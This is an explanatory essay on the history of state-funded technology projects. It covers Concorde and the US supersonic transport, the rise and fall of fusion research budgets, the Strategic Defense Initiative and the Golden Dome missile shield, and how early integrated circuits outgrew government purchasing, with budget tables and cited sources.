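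The treaty made stopping Concorde expensive, which gave Britain a reason to continue apart from the money it had already spent. Britain may have had only bad choices, including continuing. People often explain Concorde by sunk costs, the tendency to keep paying for something because one has already paid so much. Money already spent is gone either way, so a sensible decision compares only the remaining cost with the likely return. Americans heard the sunk-cost argument too. Representative William Whitehurst thought it foolish to stop when the government had gone four-fifths of the way. The economist Paul Samuelson replied that if $800 million down the drain was a good reason to continue, $1.8 billion would be an even better one. According to the Congressional Record, Yates told the House that finishing the prototypes would only lead to a request for another $3 billion to $4 billion for production.

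In 1977 the economist David Henderson, who had worked in the Treasury and the Ministry of Aviation, tried to estimate the loss. Economists do this by adding up what a country spent on a project, converting it to the prices of one year, and subtracting what the project earned or saved. They usually also count what the money could have earned elsewhere, which matters a great deal when spending comes early and income late. Suppose a government spends £100 million on an aircraft in 1965 and earns £20 million from it in 1975. Without counting what the money could have earned elsewhere, the loss is £80 million. If the money could have earned 5% a year above inflation, it would have grown to £163 million by 1975, so the loss is £143 million.

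Henderson estimated the combined loss on Concorde and the Advanced Gas-Cooled Reactor, a British nuclear power station design, at £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices (Kelsey 2023, *When Missions Fail*). That was 12 to 13 times what all British universities spent on research and development in a year. Henderson called the projects "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind".

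Henderson blamed the way British governments took advice. Engineers inside the state who favoured the projects had a near monopoly on what ministers heard. Civil servants kept information within their own departments because they thought it improper to share it, and because their advice was anonymous, nobody felt personally responsible for it. Kelsey checked this account against government records and agrees about the engineers and the departments. He disagrees with Henderson's claim that nobody learned anything, because officials cut back both programmes in the 1970s and Britain never attempted another Concorde.

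Bad advice cannot be the whole explanation, because Washington had the same problem. In 1969 Nixon's own reviewers were largely negative about the SST, but the official who summarised their work made it sound much more favourable. Garwin led a second review that recommended ending government support, and the White House kept his report secret until August 1971, after Congress had cancelled the plane. When the Interior Secretary, Walter Hickel, sent Nixon a sceptical letter, the White House returned it with the awkward paragraphs marked for deletion. The difference was that Congress could hold public hearings, call its own experts and refuse the next year's money, and it had no partner government to answer to.

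### The case for building them

The strongest American argument for building a supersonic airliner was that somebody would build one and every airline would then have to buy it. American manufacturers had made 84% of the airliners in the non-communist world, and Magruder's office expected them to lose 15 percentage points of market share if Concorde and other European airliners succeeded. Treasury Secretary John Connally forecast that an American SST would improve the trade balance by up to $22 billion over twenty years. Supporters also argued that two prototypes could do no harm and would answer the environmental questions. In *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, Nixon promised not to allow production until all the environmental concerns had been satisfied.

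British supporters had more reason to worry about their industry. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had suffered a series of fatal crashes, and Boeing and Douglas had taken its market. Many officials saw a supersonic plane as the last chance to keep Britain in the business. The French wanted the skills in materials, machining and electronics that the project would bring.

The trade forecast was weak even at the time. Milton Friedman accused the government of using "demonstrable fallacies", and other critics pointed out that the forecast ignored what Americans would spend abroad when they could get there faster. The claim that every airline would have to buy supersonic jets was more plausible, but Concorde's sales did not support it. Only fourteen entered service, all with the state airlines of Britain and France, and production ended in 1979. By Bell's figures, a full Concorde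 burned more than six times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a full 747, and jet fuel had become much more expensive by the time Concorde entered service in 1976. The Tu-144 did worse. It was uncomfortable and burned a lot of fuel, and even Aeroflot, which had no shareholders to satisfy, carried passengers on it for only a few months in 1977 and 1978.

British Airways eventually made money flying Concorde between London and New York, but only if one excludes the cost of developing and buying the planes. The industrial benefit is harder to judge, since engineers certainly learned a great deal from Concorde but might have learned as much if the same money had gone into a plane that sold. British firms later did better by supplying engines for American airliners and joining Airbus.

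### Supersonic flight in 2026

No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. Private companies are trying to bring supersonic travel back. The best known is Boom Supersonic, an American firm whose small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025. Its planned airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 people at Mach 1.7, and United, American and Japan Airlines have placed orders or taken options. None of the three big engine makers agreed to build its engine, so Boom is developing its own. In December 2025 the company said it would also sell a version of the engine as a generator for data centres and use the profits to help pay for the plane.

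In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days and replace it with noise limits. The order set deadlines of December 2026 for proposing a permanent standard and June 2027 for finalizing it. NASA is flying the X-59, an experimental aircraft designed to soften the sonic boom to a thump. Boom Supersonic intends to fly overland at no more than about Mach 1.3, at altitudes where the shock waves bend back upwards before they reach the ground. It says this would cut a coast-to-coast flight by up to 90 minutes.

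## Why did fusion funding rise tenfold and then halve?

Magnetic fusion machines usually fuse two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, in a gas heated to about 100 million °C and held in place by magnetic fields. They need to be large because a bigger body of gas keeps its heat longer, which gives more of the atomic nuclei time to fuse.

Congress rapidly increased fusion funding in the 1970s, when Americans were worried about energy, and cut it once oil was cheap and the federal deficit was large. It never held a vote on fusion like the one that ended the supersonic airliner program. Committees praised fusion's promise in much the same words for decades while its funding rose and fell.

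### The budget from 1969 to 1999

*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) lists every federal appropriation for magnetic fusion up to 2000. These are some of the most important years.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation ($m) | In 2000 dollars ($m) | During the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 29 | 130 | Soviet scientists announce a breakthrough |
| 1972 | 33 | 126 | Last year before the rise |
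| 1974 | 57 | 190 | Arab oil embargo |
| 1977 | 312 | 815 | Peak after inflation |
| 1981 | 394 | 727 | President Carter signs the fusion act |
| 1984 | 471 | 739 | Peak in cash |
| 1986 | 383 | 564 | A new machine closes unused |
| 1988 | 335 | 464 | |
| 1995 | 373 | 411 | Republicans win Congress |
| 1996 | 244 | 263 | Congress cuts the budget by a third |
| 1999 | 230 | 235 | Congress pays only to wind up work on ITER |

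The fusion budget grew tenfold in cash terms between 1972 and 1979, but inflation was high, and in constant dollars it grew only about sixfold. Inflation also hid the start of the decline, because the cash budget kept rising for seven years after its real value had peaked. By 1999 the real budget had fallen about 70% from that peak.

### How the oil shocks raised the budget

In 1968 Soviet scientists reported far better results than anyone else had achieved, using a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. A British team took its own instruments to Moscow the next year and confirmed the results. American laboratories began building tokamaks, and members of Congress complained that the American programme was too slow, but its budget stayed at about $30 million.

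The increases began in fiscal 1973, which ended more than three months before the Arab oil embargo. Energy prices were already rising, and in June 1973 President Nixon announced that he would nearly double federal energy research over five years. After the embargo, the fusion budget grew much faster, almost doubling in 1975 and doubling again in 1977. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Starpower* (1987), a study for Congress, also attributes the increases to the environmental movement and growing opposition to ordinary nuclear power, which splits atoms and leaves long-lived radioactive waste.

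Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the programme, wanted visible results from the funding. *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (Conn, 1999) describes a meeting between Christmas and New Year 1974 at which they asked for a machine that could demonstrate fusion's potential for no more than $100 million. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had studied a machine that would reach ignition, the point at which the reaction keeps itself going, but it would have cost far more. Princeton offered to aim for breakeven, the point at which fusion produces as much power as is used to heat the gas. Its proposal became the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), which eventually cost more than $300 million.

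The programme's director also insisted that the machine burn tritium, which is radioactive and awkward to handle, although many researchers thought this was premature. He wanted to produce real fusion power partly because the public would find it more convincing than an equivalent result in deuterium alone.

### Target dates and their price

In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration, successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, published a plan in which the date of a demonstration fusion power plant depended on how much money Congress provided. With enough funding for a series of test machines, the plant could be running in the late 1990s. President Ford's administration chose a cheaper, slower course that would delay it until 2005 to 2010. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy called the delay "unacceptable" and added money.

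The Department of Energy (DOE), which took over next, gave Congress cost estimates for two schedules in 1979. Building a plant by 1995 would cost a total of $12.1 billion, and building one by 2000 would cost $11.9 billion. But the faster schedule needed more than $1 billion in some years, while the slower one needed at most $700 million a year. Rowberg thinks these annual sums were the main reason officials did not choose the faster schedule. Even the slower one would have needed roughly double the existing budget.

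A year later, Congress endorsed the ambition in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which Carter signed on 7 October 1980. The Act set a goal of running an engineering test device by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. It set out budget increases of 25% in both 1982 and 1983 and a doubling within seven years, before allowing for inflation. But it only authorised the spending and did not guarantee the money.

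### Why nobody carried out the Act

Carter lost the presidential election four weeks after signing the Act. The Reagan administration believed that government should pay for long-term research and leave demonstration plants to industry. Fusion benefited at first because it was far from the market. In its first full budget, the administration asked for $460 million for fusion, up from $396 million, while cutting the request for renewable energy research from $654 million to $242 million. But the same principle ruled out the demonstration plant.

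The oil crisis then ended. High interest rates brought on a recession, cars had become more efficient, and demand for oil fell so far that the exporting countries could not keep the price high. Fusion had never been a quick answer to an oil shortage, and even during the crisis DOE officials did not expect the country to need it until well into the twenty-first century.

By 1983 the programme had fallen well short of what the Act called for. *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (GAO, 1983) found that the year's $466 million in funding was 24% below the intended level. DOE had dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant, and instead planned a single reactor of intermediate size, after which industry would take over. Industry representatives told GAO, Congress's auditor, that companies would not commit large sums until somebody had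 built a prototype that proved fusion could be profitable.

DOE had also stopped building a facility to test how materials withstand the neutrons that fusion gives off. The director of its research office said the facility would have produced the necessary data in three to five years. A smaller machine already in use would need 500 to 2,000 years.

The larger cuts came after 1985, when the administration tried to reduce the deficit. Its request fell from $483 million for fiscal 1985 to $333 million for 1987, and in several years Congress provided less than requested. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1987 that funding was about half its peak in real terms, and that neither poor results nor gloomier prospects had caused the fall. By Rowberg's figures, funding that year was 61% of the peak, probably because he adjusted for inflation differently, and funding fell to about half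 the peak by 1990. Under the Act, the 1988 budget should have been $788 million, but Congress appropriated $335 million.

### The machine that nobody switched on

The Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California was a rival to the tokamak. It was a long tube with strong magnets at each end to reflect escaping particles back into the middle. Edwin Kintner, a senior DOE official, supported it partly because he wanted tokamak researchers "to have to look over their shoulders". In 1979 Livermore proposed more than tripling its size to use a new design, without waiting to test the design on a smaller machine.

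About 300 people attended the dedication on 21 February 1986. DOE shut the machine down the same day, and nobody ever switched it on. Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility* recounts that Energy Secretary John Herrington had sent a letter congratulating the staff, expressing regret and explaining that "we must bring the deficit under control". A local congressman put the cost at $350 million, and Conn puts it at close to $400 million. The laboratory reused some parts and scrapped the rest in 1998.

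The deficit was only part of the reason. The budget could not cover the running costs of both MFTF-B and TFTR, so DOE had to choose between them. Conn says results from existing mirror machines had been disappointing while tokamaks kept improving. Waiting for the smaller experiment might have saved much of the money.

### Leaving ITER

At their Geneva summit in 1985, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to work together on fusion. This led to the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER), a large tokamak that the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan would design together. The American programme came to depend on ITER. As budgets tightened in the early 1990s, managers gave up most other approaches to concentrate on tokamaks and on work for ITER.

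This left the programme vulnerable when Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and set out to balance the budget. ITER would cost about $10 billion to build, and a planned American successor to TFTR about $1 billion. Congress cut fusion funding by about 35%, from $373 million to $244 million, for fiscal 1996, though the cut is given as 40% in Rowberg's summary. The successor was cancelled, and TFTR shut down in 1997.

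In 1998 Congress ordered DOE to leave ITER once the engineering design was complete. The partners had postponed their decision on construction, and the House Appropriations Committee doubted that the partners would meet their commitments and that the tokamak was the most promising technology. Congress also moved fusion from the energy budget to the science budget, where it no longer had a target date for a power plant.

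### Did outside events set the budget?

Conn, who had worked on fusion since about 1970 and chaired DOE's advisory committee during the cuts, argued that outside events had caused every large rise and fall in fusion funding. He thought scientific progress had at best brought small increases and perhaps limited the cuts. He advised researchers to keep a broad programme with designs ready so that they could use the next crisis.

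Fusion funding mostly did not follow technical progress. After the tokamak breakthrough of 1968, the budget did not rise in real terms over the next four years. Between the 1950s and 1987, researchers raised temperatures 200-fold and a combined measure of density and confinement 10,000-fold, but by 1987 funding was falling. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) recounts that TFTR and its European counterpart each produced more than 10 million watts of fusion power in the mid-1990s. Congress closed TFTR soon afterwards.

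Laser fusion is a useful comparison because the same government funded it over the same years. Lasers crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart. Researchers had asked for a much larger laser since the mid-1980s without success. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted underground nuclear tests, and weapons designers who had opposed the laser now needed it to check that their bombs would still work. Laser fusion's annual budget rose from about $200 million to more than $500 million. Both kinds of fusion were producing good results, but weapons designers needed only laser fusion.

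Conn's explanation fits other periods less well. The increases of the 1970s began before the embargo, after officials said at hearings that fusion might be shown to work by 1980 if Congress provided enough money. The second oil shock, in 1979, helped produce an Act but little new money. Conn also says that the Geneva summit protected the budget in the later 1980s, yet appropriations fell by 24% between 1985 and 1988. Some outside event can easily be found near any budget change, so it is just as important to consider the events that changed nothing.

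He also gives too little weight to bad news from the research. Since the late 1960s officials had been promising results within about ten years, or a power plant within about twenty-five. In 1984 DOE told the House Appropriations Committee that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years away, which troubled the committee. Rowberg regards the realisation that fusion would take decades as a turning point.

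Supporters of fusion reply that the dates slipped because the money never came. Dean, who ran an association that promotes fusion, thought researchers would probably have achieved ignition by 2004 if Congress had paid for a machine planned for the early 1990s. This is possible, but nobody can test it. The best tokamaks of the 1990s produced about 60% as much power as they used to heat the gas, while a working reactor would need to produce more than ten times its heating power. With more money, researchers would have learned sooner whether fusion was practical, but they might have found that its electricity was too expensive.

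### Who pays for fusion now

The federal fusion programme received $790 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). After inflation, that is a little over half of the 1977 peak. ITER, which the United States had rejoined, took about 30% of the programme's budget from 2020 to 2023.

Private investors now put in much more. Fusion companies around the world raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026 and $14.24 billion over six years, according to an industry survey of 56 companies (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026). The annual total was up 69% (Marshall, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, 2026). In August the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems raised another $1 billion, the largest single round since its own $1.8 billion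 in 2021 (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). Investors are taking the risk that industry refused in 1983, although nobody has yet built the prototype.

*Nuclear energy boom* (Sandle, 2026) attributes the rush into fusion and new kinds of fission reactor to AI's demand for electricity, and reports that nine nuclear start-ups reached billion-dollar valuations in 2026. AI cannot have started the fusion boom, since Commonwealth's largest funding round came a year before ChatGPT, but it may well be sustaining it. Microsoft and Google, which both run large data centres, have agreed to buy power from fusion companies, Microsoft from Helion and Google from Commonwealth.

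These agreements normally pay only when a plant delivers electricity, so they do not yet provide revenue to replace investors' money. In the 2026 survey, 71% of the companies expected a fusion plant to supply the grid by the 2030s. The companies named funding as their main short-term problem and included the need for materials that can withstand neutrons among their long-term ones.

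## What ended the Strategic Defense Initiative?

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) lost its original purpose when the Cold War ended, but Congress had already halted its growth. Funding levelled off in fiscal 1988, about four years before the Soviet Union broke up, because lawmakers doubted the system would work, disliked its cost and wanted to preserve the arms-control treaty it would break. In 1993 the government gave up its plan to put weapons in space. It kept paying for other kinds of missile defence, and by 2002 its annual spending on them was nearly twice SDI's peak, not adjusted for inflation.

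### A shield against Soviet missiles

Reagan announced the idea for the Strategic Defense Initiative on 23 March 1983, in a few paragraphs at the end of a televised speech about the defence budget. He asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and warned that this might take until the end of the century or longer. *From the Archive* (Reagan, Cooper and Abrahamson) reprints the speech with a defence of the programme by two of its former directors. *They Called It Star Wars* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) reports that few senior officials knew of the plan until just before the broadcast. The next day Senator Edward Kennedy attacked it as "reckless 'Star Wars' schemes", which gave the programme its lasting nickname.

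Until then, the United States had relied on deterrence, the threat to answer any nuclear attack with its own. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union restricted defences to support deterrence, since a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Each side could defend two sites, and from 1974 only one. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) recounts that the United States built its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and shut it down four months after it became fully operational.

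SDI's planners wanted to attack Soviet missiles at every stage of their flight. The Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Defenses* (1989) describes four stages.

| Stage | Duration | What helps the defender | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3 to 5 minutes | The rocket is hot, easy to see and still carries all its warheads | Some of the defence must already be in space |
| Post-boost | Several minutes | Some warheads are still on board | The small motors are harder to see |
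| Midcourse | About 20 minutes | The flight is long and predictable | Decoys travel exactly like warheads |
| Terminal | Half a minute to 2 minutes | The atmosphere destroys light decoys | Each interceptor can protect only a small area |

Several layers of defence can stop far more warheads than one. Suppose the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads and each of four layers destroyed 80% of those that reached it. The first layer would let through 2,000, the second 400, the third 80 and the last 16. If each layer stopped only half, 625 would get through. If decoys completely defeated the midcourse layer and the other three still stopped 80% each, the number getting through would be 80, enough to destroy dozens of cities.

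The programme worked on kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by colliding with it, and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams, which would strike at or near the speed of light. The physicist Edward Teller promoted an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion in space.

### Why many physicists doubted it

Decoys were one of the most difficult technical problems. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a cheap decoy keeps pace with a real warhead, and one missile can carry many decoys. CBO thought the problem might never be solved, because "for every technological approach there is likely to be a countermeasure". The Soviet Union could also shorten the boost stage by building rockets that burned out faster, or attack the defender's satellites.

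Directed-energy weapons were far from ready. In 1987 an American Physical Society study group concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to learn whether they could work and survive an attack. A separate GAO report on these weapons in 1993, also titled *Ballistic Missile Defense*, found that managers still needed another four years and $777 million before they could decide whether to fund demonstrations of the main space-based weapons.

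Supporters could point to real achievements, such as a 1986 test in which one rocket stage rammed another in orbit, thirteen months after work on the experiment began. But hitting one target that the same team had launched is much easier than finding thousands of warheads among decoys.

SDI's goal also became less clear. Reagan once compared the shield to a roof that keeps off the rain, but wrote in his memoirs that he had never thought of it as impenetrable. Phase I, the first system the Pentagon planned to deploy, would only have blunted a Soviet first strike. Unlike Apollo, SDI had no agreed measure of success, and only a nuclear war could have fully tested the shield.

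### What Reagan and Bush asked for, and what Congress gave

The table shows what each president requested and what Congress authorised and appropriated, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. The shortfall is the request minus the appropriation.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($bn) | Authorised ($bn) | Appropriated ($bn) | Shortfall | During the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
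| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 22% | First full SDI budget |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 24% | Reagan and Gorbachev meet in Geneva |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 33% | Reykjavik summit |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 31% | Pentagon halves its estimate for Phase I |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 18% | George H. W. Bush takes office |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 13% | Berlin Wall falls |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 36% | Gulf War; Bush narrows the goal |
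| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 21% | Soviet Union dissolves |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 30% | "End of the Star Wars era" |
| 1994 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 26% | First Clinton budget |

The shortfalls average 25% up to 1993, while GAO reports an average of 29%, with no year below 20%. The agency may have listed some requests after the White House lowered them. President Bush, for example, asked for less in 1990 than Reagan had planned.

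The fight over fiscal 1986 was typical. In October 1985 the House Appropriations Committee voted for $2.5 billion and rejected a proposal for $2.1 billion by 31 votes to 23, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Votes $2.5 Billion for ‘Star Wars’ Research*. Reagan was about to meet Gorbachev in Geneva, and a Texas Republican argued that members should not oppose the president "as he is facing the other superpower". Congress eventually provided about $2.75 billion, a billion dollars less than Reagan wanted but twice the previous year's sum.

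Even with these cuts, SDI's share of Pentagon research money rose from 3.7% in fiscal 1984 to 10% in 1988. It received $3.7 billion in 1989. The next largest research project, the B-2 bomber, got $2.2 billion, and the Pentagon's 1980s computing programme got far less. A CBO official told a House committee that the administration's plans would give SDI 23% of research money by 1992 (Hale, 1987). The Pentagon expected almost no growth in the total, so other projects would have had to shrink, which gave their backers a reason to resist.

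SDI's managers made matters worse by planning each year as if Congress would grant the full request, so they started more projects than they could afford and then cut them back. GAO found that they cancelled Starlab, an experiment in aiming weapons in space, after investing $600 million. They also built a $72.4 million facility for a large laser project that they soon scaled back. The cuts fell hardest on advanced technologies such as lasers, although Hale said most analysts thought these offered the best chance of an effective defence.

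Even with enough money, the first phase probably could not have been in place by 1993, though Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, believed it could. As late as 1990, the programme was preparing for a deployment decision in 1993 without planning to test the system's parts together first.

### The treaty, the cost and the end of the Cold War

The ABM Treaty banned space-based defences. The Reagan administration argued that it allowed tests of weapons based on new physical principles, but Congress refused to pay for any test that violated the traditional interpretation. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to eliminate all long-range ballistic missiles within ten years. The deal failed because Reagan would not confine SDI to the laboratory. Public approval of SDI rose to 73%, but Congress cut his next SDI budget request by 31%.

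Cost was another weakness. The Pentagon's estimate for Phase I fell 62%, from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion in November 1989. Some of the drop came from better design, especially Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors that would orbit separately instead of sharing large carrier satellites. But the Pentagon had also reduced the quantities and changed how it estimated costs. Congress could not rely on an estimate that changed so much. Meanwhile, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law set ceilings on the federal deficit, which was also putting pressure on fusion funding.

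The Soviet threat then began to fade. In January 1990 the Pentagon cut $167 billion from its five-year plan. That summer Time reported that the House had cut the administration's SDI request by almost $2 billion, to $3 billion. GAO had just called deployment "premature and fraught with high risk". SDI's final budget was $2.9 billion, down 28% from the year before, the steepest fall in the program's history.

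### The revival of 1991

In January 1991 Bush narrowed SDI's goal to stopping an accidental launch or a limited attack from any country. The new plan would cost about $41 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Program Blooms as Cold War Fades*. The Gulf War began the same month, and Americans watched on television as Patriot missiles appeared to destroy Iraqi Scuds. The defence analyst John Pike said at the time that "people saw the Patriot on CNN, and they thought it worked". Analysts later disputed how many Scuds the Patriots had hit.

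Congress raised SDI's budget to $4.1 billion for fiscal 1992, the most it ever received, while cutting other weapons. Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had backed deep cuts in defence spending in 1990 but now supported a limited shield. The analyst Barry Blechman thought many centrist Democrats had found it hard to explain to voters why they should not have protection.

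Congress accepted only part of the plan. In the Missile Defense Act of December 1991, it told the Pentagon to prepare defences for troops abroad and one site in the United States, but kept space-based interceptors out of the first deployment. The Soviet Union dissolved the same month. By then Congress had reasons to fund missile defence that did not depend on a Soviet attack, but it would not fund the orbiting weapons that had made SDI distinctive.

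### Did SDI collapse in 1993?

In May 1993 Aspin, by then President Clinton's defence secretary, announced "the end of the Star Wars era". He said the government was giving up a crash programme against a threat that had receded. He renamed the organisation that ran SDI the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and made it report to an under secretary instead of to him. Its first priority became protecting troops and allies from shorter-range missiles, and its second was defending the United States.

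The government had spent $30.4 billion by then. Aspin cut the outgoing administration's request for fiscal 1994 from $6.4 billion to $3.8 billion, which was still as much as Congress had given the year before. Congress then provided only $2.8 billion.

Missile defence continued after the Strategic Defense Initiative ended. Its budget fell by about a third from its 1992 peak, then began to recover in 1996, when Congress gave the programme more than President Clinton had asked for. North Korea's test of a missile that flew over Japan raised new fears. The Congressional Research Service's *Missile Defense* (2005) describes how President George W. Bush sought large increases and ended the distinction between defending troops and defending the country. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Before adjusting for inflation, Congress appropriated about $30 billion for missile defence from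 1985 to 1993 and $152 billion from 1994 to 2016.

Work on space weapons did collapse. Directed-energy research received $844 million in 1987, but the request for 1994 was $103 million. The Pentagon reduced Brilliant Pebbles to a research project and then cancelled it. By 2012 American missile defence consisted mainly of interceptors on land in Alaska and California and on Navy ships. SDI's money had moved to more modest weapons because the Pentagon still wanted to shoot down missiles, whereas NASA's sponsors had no further use for Moon landings.

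### What the directors said the money bought

In 1993 James Abrahamson, SDI's first director, and Henry Cooper, its last, defended the programme by arguing that the Pentagon would have spent about $30 billion on the same technologies anyway. Earlier plans partly support them. CBO found that the Pentagon had intended to spend about $11 billion on missile defence from 1985 to 1989, and Congress gave SDI roughly $14.7 billion over those years. But the earlier plans included a system to protect the new MX missile, and the Pentagon dropped that system in 1983, so it might never have spent the full $11 billion.

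They also claimed that SDI helped end the Cold War. They believed that concern about SDI was a primary reason the Soviet Union returned to arms talks in 1985, after walking out in 1983. They cited former Soviet officials, including one who thought SDI had ended the war five years sooner. On this view, the $167 billion cut from the defence plan in 1990 repaid the investment more than five times over. Gorbachev certainly worried about SDI, as Reykjavik showed. But crediting it with the whole saving assumes that it was decisive, and the Soviet Union also had a failing economy and a costly war in Afghanistan.

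The technical benefits are easier to check. They were useful, but small for the $30 billion spent. The price of one type of infrared camera fell from $1 million to $35,000, and its maker sold more than $20 million worth commercially. Astronomers used optics developed for laser weapons to sharpen images from ground-based telescopes. GAO expected 97 commercial products by the end of 1993.

### Golden Dome

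President Trump ordered a new national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025 and said it would be fully working before his term ends in January 2029. It is meant to protect the whole country from ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles, using weapons and sensors on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). SDI dealt only with ballistic missiles.

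Trump first put the cost of his Golden Dome missile defense system at $175 billion (PBS, 2026), and the budget is now $185 billion. In May 2026, CBO estimated that a system matching his order could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Acquisition would account for just over $1 trillion of that (DefenseScoop, 2026).

The interceptors in orbit would cost about $720 billion, in part because they would need regular replacement, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The interceptors have only three to five minutes to reach a missile, so they must fly low, where traces of air drag them down within about five years. CBO assumed 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, or about $172 billion for the first set. Replacing nearly 1,600 of them would cost roughly another $35 billion each year.

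General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, rejects CBO's figure and says he will stay within $185 billion. CBO had to price a design of its own because the administration had not published one, so the two figures could both be right, but for different systems. A system costing a sixth as much would almost certainly protect much less. Even CBO's version would probably fail against an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026).

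Physicists have again raised doubts about orbiting interceptors. *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a 2025 American Physical Society report estimating that at least 1,600 might be needed for each modern solid-fuel missile, because most satellites are on the wrong side of the Earth at any moment. By that estimate, 7,800 interceptors could stop about five such missiles launched together.

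Golden Dome's funding is less secure than SDI's was. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that all of it so far has come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills without the 60 votes most laws need. Golden Dome received $24.4 billion that way in 2025, and almost all of the $17.5 billion in the latest request depends on the same procedure. The programme had committed 90% of its money by August 2026, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports Guetlein's warning that the effort would probably end if Congress did not approve more.

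Senators from both parties asked for better information about Golden Dome at a hearing on 29 September. Angus King, an independent from Maine, said that covering the whole country seemed "not in the cards" and asked who would be left out. A CBO official told the senators that the Golden Dome office had given CBO its first briefing only five days earlier. In November the White House asked Congress to include money for Golden Dome and the extra money for NASA in the next stopgap law. That law will need votes from both parties in the Senate, unlike a reconciliation bill.

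## Why do some technologies outlive their state funding?

Integrated circuits and the internet both began with the American government as almost their only customer, and both kept growing after it became a minor one. Two government efforts to develop artificial intelligence in the 1980s, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme and Japan's Fifth Generation project, ended with few buyers for the machines they had promised. The main difference was whether private customers arrived before government funding ended. Those customers came when a technology worked and was cheap enough to buy in small amounts.

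### What Apollo and Minuteman bought

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts several transistors and the connections between them on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built a working version in 1958, and the next year Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out a practical way to manufacture it. The first chips were slow and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced. Few customers other than the builders of missile and spacecraft computers would pay so much to save space and weight.

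In 1962 NASA chose chips for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) credits these two decisions with moving chips into large-scale production. IBM, the transistor makers' biggest private customer, had decided against using chips in its new 360 computers.

Published figures for the government's share of the market differ. *The Integrated Circuit*, from History of Computer Communications, counts shipments to the federal government, while a table in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) divides sales by type of user.

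| Year | Total chip shipments ($m) | Government share, History of Computer Communications | Government share, Mowery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% | |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% | 55% |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% | |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | |
| 1969 | 413 | | 36% |
| 1974 | 1,204 | | 20% |
| 1978 | 2,080 | | 10% |

The two sets of figures agree on total shipments in 1965, so they must differ over which sales to count as government purchases. The higher figure includes chips that went into equipment for federal agencies. The lower one counts computers separately, and these may include some that the government ended up using. By either count, the government bought most chips in 1965 but only about a third by the end of the decade.

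Apollo's own share is less certain. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) puts it at 60% of American chip production in 1963. It also reports that the first version of the Apollo computer took nearly 200,000 chips at an average of $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total. Even if all of them had arrived in 1963, they would have made up no more than 38% of that year's $16 million in shipments. The 60% may include chips for other Apollo equipment, or it may be too high.

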